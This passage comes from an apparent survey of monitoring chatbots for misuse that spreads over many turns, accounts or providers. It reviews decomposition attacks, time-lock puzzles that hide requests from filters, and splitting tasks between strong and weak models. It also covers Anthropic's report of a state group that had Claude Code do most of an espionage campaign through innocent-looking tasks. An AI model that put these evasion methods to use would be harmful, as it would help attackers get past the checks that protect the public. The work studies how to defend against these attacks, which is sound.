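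Another control shows a version of the prompt shortcut. The researchers copied each harmful conversation up to a certain point and then had the agent refuse. When the agent refused at the point where it would first have committed to harm, monitors that judge actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations with most models. These conversations contained a developing harmful plan, but the agent never carried it out. The flags may be useful to an operator who wants to know about suspicious users, but an operator who wants to stop harmful actions would be interrupting conversations that the agent had already handled correctly.

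Monitoring takes more compute the more often the monitor runs. The action monitor makes one call after each message from the agent, and the extracting monitor makes two, one to select quotations and one to judge them. Checking every message, including those from users and tools, takes even more calls. Extraction improved timing by six points over the action monitor, so whether it is worth twice as many calls depends on how much an early flag disrupts the agent's work.

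All these results come from simulated conversations that a single model wrote, and language models also labeled where each harm window starts. When two of these models labeled the same 40 conversations, they chose the same message in 67.5% of cases, so a difference of a few percentage points in the on-time share means little.

### Harmless conversations with the same shape

Harmless users also divide tasks into small questions, because each answer raises the next question and models often do better with one small request than with a long list. A chemistry student may ask about a reaction, then a solvent, then a temperature. Someone learning to defend a network may ask how attackers get in, what they look for and how they hide. Learning moves from general to specific, so these questions can look like an escalation. Since malicious conversations are rare, most sequences like these come from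 harmless users.

Tests of multi-turn monitors often make harmful and harmless conversations easier to tell apart than they really are. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik note that in CoSafe, a dataset of 1,800 conversations, every harmful conversation has three user messages and every harmless one has one, so counting messages gives a perfect AUC of 1. They built a benchmark in which every conversation has eight user messages and each harmful conversation has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. But GPT-4o mini, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 all reached an AUC of about 1 without any special training on a version reworded by a language model, so artificial pairs can still be easy to separate.

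On conversations written by people, all with three user messages, Llama Guard's AUC dropped to 0.695, while Qwen3Guard's stayed at 0.997. The monitor that Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik had trained on artificial conversations reached 0.919. Even this test may be too easy, because the harmful conversations came from people who were deliberately attacking a model and the harmless ones came from ordinary ChatGPT use. The two groups probably differ in topic and style, so a monitor could score well without being able to distinguish an attacker from a student who asks similar questions.

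Kramár and colleagues tested that distinction more directly. Cybersecurity specialists helped them generate conversations that escalate into attacks and similar ones with no malicious turn.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a judge | 8.6% | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge | 16.0% | 20.9% | 13.1% |
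| Probe with the highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Linear probe with a moving average | 11.4% | 5.4% | 75.4% |

Every classifier except the last missed more multi-turn attacks than short ones, and the last flagged three quarters of the harmless look-alikes. The probes were trained on both multi-turn attacks and harmless multi-turn conversations, so lack of exposure doesn't explain their errors. The percentages in the last column are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests the researchers had only 61 look-alikes, so differences of a few points in that column could be due to chance.

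For some decompositions, more training wouldn't help, because a harmless user and a malicious one could send the same messages. The policy then has to specify what the monitor should look for. If the answers together form usable instructions for a weapon, they are harmful whoever asked for them, and the monitor can judge them without guessing the user's intentions. If the answers are useful for both defending and attacking a network, only the user's purpose distinguishes harmless requests from malicious ones, and the conversation may contain no evidence of that purpose.

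### Alarms that later turns could cancel

Researchers have studied similar problems for longer in conversations between people. In grooming, an adult builds a child's trust in order to abuse them. *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming* (2012) analyzed chats between offenders and adults posing as children. Forming a relationship was the most prominent of six stages of grooming, so searching for sexual keywords would miss much of the process. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), which studied an online game popular with children, notes that the same message can be harmless or part of grooming, depending on the messages around it. The researchers therefore divided the chats into 38,856 blocks of 50 lines. These blocks keep an exchange together and are short enough for a language model to read without overlooking the middle, but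 a relationship that develops over weeks would span many blocks.

Most early work identified offenders only after the conversation had ended. According to *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025), Vogt and colleagues defined early detection more formally in 2021, using one label per chat and a rule-based classifier. A single label doesn't show which messages are dangerous, and developers of streaming guards have the same problem with whole-response labels. The 2025 study instead labels each turn with the offender's strategy so that the detector can learn when the risk arises.

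Research on online arguments has looked more closely at false alarms. The task, known as Conversations Gone Awry, is to predict during a discussion whether it will end in a personal attack. *Trouble on the Horizon* (2019) introduced a model that updates its forecast as the discussion develops, without being told how many comments remain. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on 19,578 discussions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, half of which ended with a comment that moderators removed for hostility. The models were not given that last comment. An alarm at any earlier comment counted as a prediction that the discussion would derail.

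| Model | Derailments predicted | False alarms | Average warning (comments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT, the model from 2019 | 81.1% | 55.5% | 4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 76.0% | 34.6% | 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.1% | 34.2% | 3.9 |

The last column, which researchers call the mean horizon, corresponds to the detection lead. CRAFT gave the earliest warnings, but it raised false alarms in more than half of the civil discussions. A model's average warning may be long simply because it raises alarms easily.

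Tran and colleagues also asked whether forecasts recover, meaning that a model raises an alarm but no longer predicts an attack by the end of the discussion. A recovery is correct if the discussion stayed civil and incorrect if it derailed:

recovery = (correct recoveries − incorrect recoveries) / number of discussions

For Gemma 2, correct recoveries made up 8.4% of all discussions and incorrect ones 6.6%, for a score of 1.8 percentage points. Half of the discussions stayed civil, and the model raised false alarms in 17.1% of all discussions. It later withdrew about half of these false alarms and about a sixth of its correct alarms. If only its final forecast counted, it would flag 63% of the derailing discussions and 17% of the civil ones. Waiting for that forecast would halve the false alarms, but the warning would come just one comment before the attack.

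The system in *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) simulates how a tense discussion might continue, and postpones the alarm if the discussion could plausibly calm down. This substantially reduced false alarms without making the forecasts less accurate. SafeDream also simulates how a conversation might continue, but uses the simulations to raise an alarm sooner when a model seems likely to comply with a harmful request.

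Whether a chatbot's monitor can safely postpone an alarm depends on the kind of harm. During an escalation, the answers are harmless until the compliance point, so waiting adds little risk as long as the monitor checks each request before the model responds. In a decomposition, the user keeps every answer, so the monitor can wait only until the request whose answer would complete the harmful task. To identify that request, it needs a record of what the earlier answers provided.

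## What lies beyond the reach of monitoring one conversation?

A monitor that covers a whole conversation still can't follow a task that the user continues in another conversation. Someone who wants to get onto the neighbor's Wi-Fi can ask today where routers have their default password printed, and next week, in a new conversation, how to connect a device with it. Each conversation then contains only a question that anyone might ask. The user can also ask the second question from another account or put it to another company's chatbot.

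| Where the user asks the questions | Who could still see all of them |
|---|---|
| One conversation | A monitor that reads the whole conversation |
| Several conversations, one account | The provider, if it links them by account |
| Several accounts with one provider | The provider, if it can tell that the accounts belong together |
| Several providers | No single provider |

### Dividing a task among models

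Users can also split a task between models with different abilities and safeguards. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies tasks in which a strong model with good safeguards does the difficult but harmless parts and a weaker model without safeguards does the easy but malicious ones. Such combinations produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone. The strong model's answers can all be harmless, so even a perfect guard on them would have nothing to flag.

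In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much the strong model adds, using 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refused and that weak models without safeguards usually got wrong. Asked directly, GPT-5 refused nearly all of them and got 1.3% right. A weak model did little better than guessing on its own, but it got 50.6% right when it split each question into harmless-looking ones, put them to GPT-5 and combined the answers. The multiple-choice format probably makes this easier than a real task, because the weak model only has to recognize the correct option.

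The strong model adds less when the unguarded model is already capable. Qwen3 235B, whose weights anyone can download, answered 73% of the questions correctly with or without GPT-5's help. Stricter safeguards on GPT-5 would have made no difference on this test to someone who had such a model.

### What harmless answers reveal together

Any forbidden text can be built from permitted parts, so judging each answer more strictly doesn't solve the problem. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM Censorship* that even a model limited to two possible answers could spell out a forbidden text one bit at a time. They also explain that this is often a weak threat, because the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Someone who can arrange single letters into forbidden instructions already knows the instructions. The danger therefore depends on how much the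 answers add to what the user already knew.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, turn this into a measurement. Take a question whose correct answer the policy wants to keep secret, and let p_before and p_after be the probability that the user assigns to that answer before and after talking to the model. Then

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

If the probability the user assigns to the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × log(9) = 1.98. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, the ratio is the same but the leakage is only 0.02, because the user still thinks that answer is unlikely.

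The researchers tested this on biology and chemistry questions that Llama Guard 3 flags as unsafe, and used the same guard to screen a large model's prompts and answers. When the small model Mistral 7B asked harmless-looking subquestions, the average leakage on the biology questions was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a standard automated jailbreak. The subquestions also set off fewer flags, 0.34 per attempt compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak.

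A provider could try to limit the total. Suppose it ensures that no single answer leaks more than ε on average, whoever is asking. Glukhov and colleagues prove that k answers from separate conversations then leak at most

k × ε + extra leakage from combining the answers

The extra term is zero if the answers are independent given the secret. In the earlier hospital example, it accounts for all the information revealed, because neither the patient's name nor the diagnosis reveals anything alone.

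To keep each answer within the limit, the provider can return the real answer with probability

t = ε / (the most that any single answer could leak)

and otherwise return nothing. Suppose that the worst answer leaks 2, the extra term is zero, and the provider wants 20 answers to leak no more than 1 in total. Then ε is 0.05 and t is 0.025, so 39 out of 40 questions go unanswered. The usefulness of the model falls by the same factor wherever the provider applies the rule.

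Other methods of limiting leakage also restrict honest users. Glukhov and colleagues prove that under any such limit, honest users can learn a lot only if what they want to know differs enough from the dangerous knowledge, or if the answers make a malicious user more confident of something harmless. The limit would therefore affect a toxicologist far more than a cook. The guarantee depends on the number of questions, so a person with ten accounts gets ten times the allowance. It also requires the provider to know the worst possible leakage for every kind of user, which nobody can calculate for a real chatbot. A rough version may still be practical. For example, the provider could limit detailed answers about a few dangerous topics and set a higher limit for researchers whose identity it has checked.

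### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some theorems seem to show that filtering can't work, even within one conversation. The oldest, Rice's theorem from 1953, proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given kind of behavior, unless all programs have it or none do. Since chatbots write programs, Glukhov and colleagues concluded in 2023 that no filter can always recognize the harmful ones.

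The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. It also concerns only perfect judgment of every program, so a filter can still be right about most of the programs people request. A filter can also reject every program it can't verify, but it will then reject many harmless ones.

Their second theorem covers texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can encode its answer in any reversible way the user asks for, that the user can decode it, and that the policy treats an encoded harmful text as equally harmful. Under these assumptions, a filter that checks only the output, without access to the code, can't rule out that a permitted text encodes a forbidden one, so to be consistent it has to forbid everything or allow everything.

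As with unfinished text, though, a classifier can judge by what is likely instead of what is possible, and let an ordinary soup recipe through. The theorem also doesn't cover filters that read the input as well as the output, as Glukhov and colleagues note, so it doesn't apply to an exchange classifier. Such a classifier may still be unable to decode the text, and it has no access to other conversations.

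Amer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They prove that for some policies, every guard misjudges infinitely many strings if the model can produce any possible string. This limit also applies to guards that are themselves language models. Infinitely many possible errors can still be a tiny share of real traffic, though. They also identify cases where an exact guard is possible, including systems with a maximum output length and systems that can observe and intercept every action.

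### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Most operators want a guard that uses much less computing power than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this gap can make the guard fail. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve.

The classic puzzle is to square a number many times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. Starting from 2 with n = 77, ten squarings give 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10 = 1,024, but someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by 6 × 10 = 60, which is 4. They then get 2^4 = 16 with only two squarings. When n has hundreds of digits, cryptographers assume that anyone who doesn't know its factors has to do all the squarings one after another.

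Suppose a harmful request is hidden in a time-lock puzzle, which takes a minimum amount of computing time to solve, and the puzzle is hidden in a prompt that looks ordinary. A model with enough computing time can solve the puzzle and read the request, but a much faster filter can't tell that the request is there. Ball and colleagues prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, this happens with some model and some source of harmful prompts. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist and that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's weights during use.

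The model in the proof is built to look for puzzles and obey what it finds inside. Ball and colleagues admit that this is contrived but argue that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real. They cite a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in which thieves took more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. The theorem also covers only prompt filters. The model answers the hidden request in plain text, so a filter that reads the response could still catch it.

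A separate theorem shows that a filter on responses can fail even when it has more computing time than the model. But in that proof, what makes a response harmful is hidden in a puzzle, so neither the model nor the filter can check it. This represents harms that appear only later in the world, such as those of a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Ball and colleagues note that a filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognize, so the theorem has little bearing on a response that prints a password.

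They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe and that judgment has to be part of the model. The theorems support this if "safe" means guaranteed. They don't show that filters fail to reduce harm, and their assumptions don't cover a probe, because it reads the model's activations. Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested several kinds of filter on a range of current models, giving the filters increasing amounts of computation. The estimated rate of harmful outputs fell as the filters used more computation, but always leveled off above zero.

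### Following the account

None of these theorems prevents a provider from monitoring more than one conversation, and the obvious first step is to look at conversations from the same account. In 2025, Brown and colleagues first tested Llama Guard 3 on single prompts from questions split across several prompts. Its AUC was 0.60, barely better than guessing. Training it on prompts from the same attack raised the AUC to 0.76, compared with 0.89 for ordinary jailbreaks.

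The researchers then tried to identify harmful users instead of harmful prompts. Reading a user's most recent prompts worked only until the attacker sent enough harmless ones to push the harmful ones out of the window. So they kept a buffer of up to 30 prompts with the highest suspicion scores from the user's whole history, and had a language model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. The trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, perhaps because it is worse at reasoning over a list of prompts.

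The table shows the share of flags that were correct when each method caught 90% of the harmful cases.

| Harmful share of an attacker's prompts | Each prompt judged separately | Buffer of suspicious prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |

Harmless prompts did little to hide an attacker from the buffer, but more than four out of five flags were wrong. The test was hard because its harmless users also asked about hazardous biology. Ordinary users would probably cause fewer false alarms, but attackers are also likely to be much rarer in real traffic.

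*Magnet* (2026) takes a related approach and, as its full title indicates, looks for misuse across sessions by tracking the capabilities a user accumulates.

A false alarm about an account does more damage than one about a response. In Brown and colleagues' design, the provider refuses all further requests from a flagged user. False alarms also add up over repeated reviews, as they do over repeated checks of one response. If each monthly review wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless users, independently of the other reviews, 5.8% of them would be flagged within a year. People whose work resembles misuse, such as security testers, toxicologists and crime novelists, are most at risk.

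Account-level monitoring also requires the provider to keep records of what people ask. For a harmless user, the buffer is a list of the 30 most suspicious things they have ever typed, without the conversations that would explain them. Deleting old prompts protects privacy, but it lets an attacker avoid detection by waiting until earlier requests are gone. Storing only scores hides the text, but it prevents the monitor from analyzing how the requests fit together. Human review can correct false alarms, but it requires employees to read private conversations.

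### Connecting separate accounts

An attacker can avoid an account-level monitor by opening more accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested this with exercises from cybersecurity competitions. One model divided each exercise among agents in separate accounts and described their parts as ordinary engineering work. A standard monitor caught nearly all attacks when the parts were in a single conversation, but only about 20% when they were spread over accounts.

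The team's own monitor works in four steps:

1. A standard monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. A second model converts the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents its content.
3. The system assigns the request to the group of earlier requests, from any account, whose numbers are most similar.
4. If the request is suspicious enough, or the highest scores in its group add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to block the new one.

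Comparing a request with groups of earlier requests takes much less time than comparing it with each one, and the last step rarely runs, so about 99% of requests had almost no extra delay. The monitor caught the divided attacks about 30% earlier than standard monitors did. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse variants of the same prompt across several accounts.

These tests used 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. The advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew, and that share is probably far higher in a large provider's traffic. The method also works only if the parts of an attack share something unusual. *TwinGate* (2026) presents another defense for traffic that a provider can't trace to users. It relies on a similar idea, matching requests by their apparent purpose.

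Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, consider a task split into requests that each look ordinary. Suppose three accounts each request one harmless piece of the task. The accounts could belong to one person who combines the answers, or to three strangers. If the provider sees the same requests from the same accounts in the same order in both cases, it has to treat them alike. A better classifier doesn't help, because the cases differ in what happens to the answers after release.

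Sun and colleagues tested this with 91 tasks of about four pieces each and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. If a defense can't distinguish the two kinds of request and blocks 1% of both at random, an attacker gets all four pieces 0.99^4 = 96% of the time. To stop half of these attacks, the defense would have to refuse about 16% of the harmless requests. Asking again for blocked pieces helps the attacker further. The team tried ten defenses, and each either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded a refusal limit, which was 1% for matched harmless requests and 0.5% for other traffic. On kinds of tasks new to the defenses, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

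In one favorable case, harmless requests for the same pieces come mostly from established accounts and the attacker has to use new ones, so the provider can be stricter with new accounts. This stops working when the attacker can keep retrying and learn which requests get through.

The conclusion also depends on a steady supply of accounts that the provider can't connect. Real accounts cost money and leave traces, such as payment details and unusual patterns of use. A provider can make these attacks harder by checking identities or charging for new accounts, although this also shuts out people who can't or don't want to identify themselves. It can also control how people use the answers, such as by running code only inside its own system. No single provider can do any of this when someone divides a task among several companies.

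### Investigating after the fact

Providers also investigate misuse after it has started. An investigation can take days, use the largest models and human experts, and combine evidence that seemed trivial when each response went out. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one such case. In September 2025, the company noticed suspicious use of its coding agent, Claude Code. It later attributed this activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about thirty organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. It gave Claude small tasks that looked innocent and presented the work as defensive testing. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in the campaign.

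Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organizations. According to the 2026 paper by Brown and colleagues, the company recognized the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic doesn't say how the group divided its activity among accounts, so the case supports looking beyond one conversation more than it supports any particular way of connecting accounts.

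The same way of working has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports it among every type of attacker the company investigated, from state espionage services to lone individuals. The report also shows a weakness of account-level monitoring. Criminals stole a key that gave a company's software access to an AI model, then used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The account behind a stolen key has a real owner and an ordinary history, and blocking it interrupts the victim's work. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how much misuse its investigators missed.

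The findings of an investigation can help a provider train better classifiers, close accounts and warn other companies. But closing an account only prevents further requests, and, as Pramod and colleagues point out, nobody can recall stolen data that an agent has already sent. A warning can still limit some kinds of damage, because an organization that learns of a stolen password can change it.
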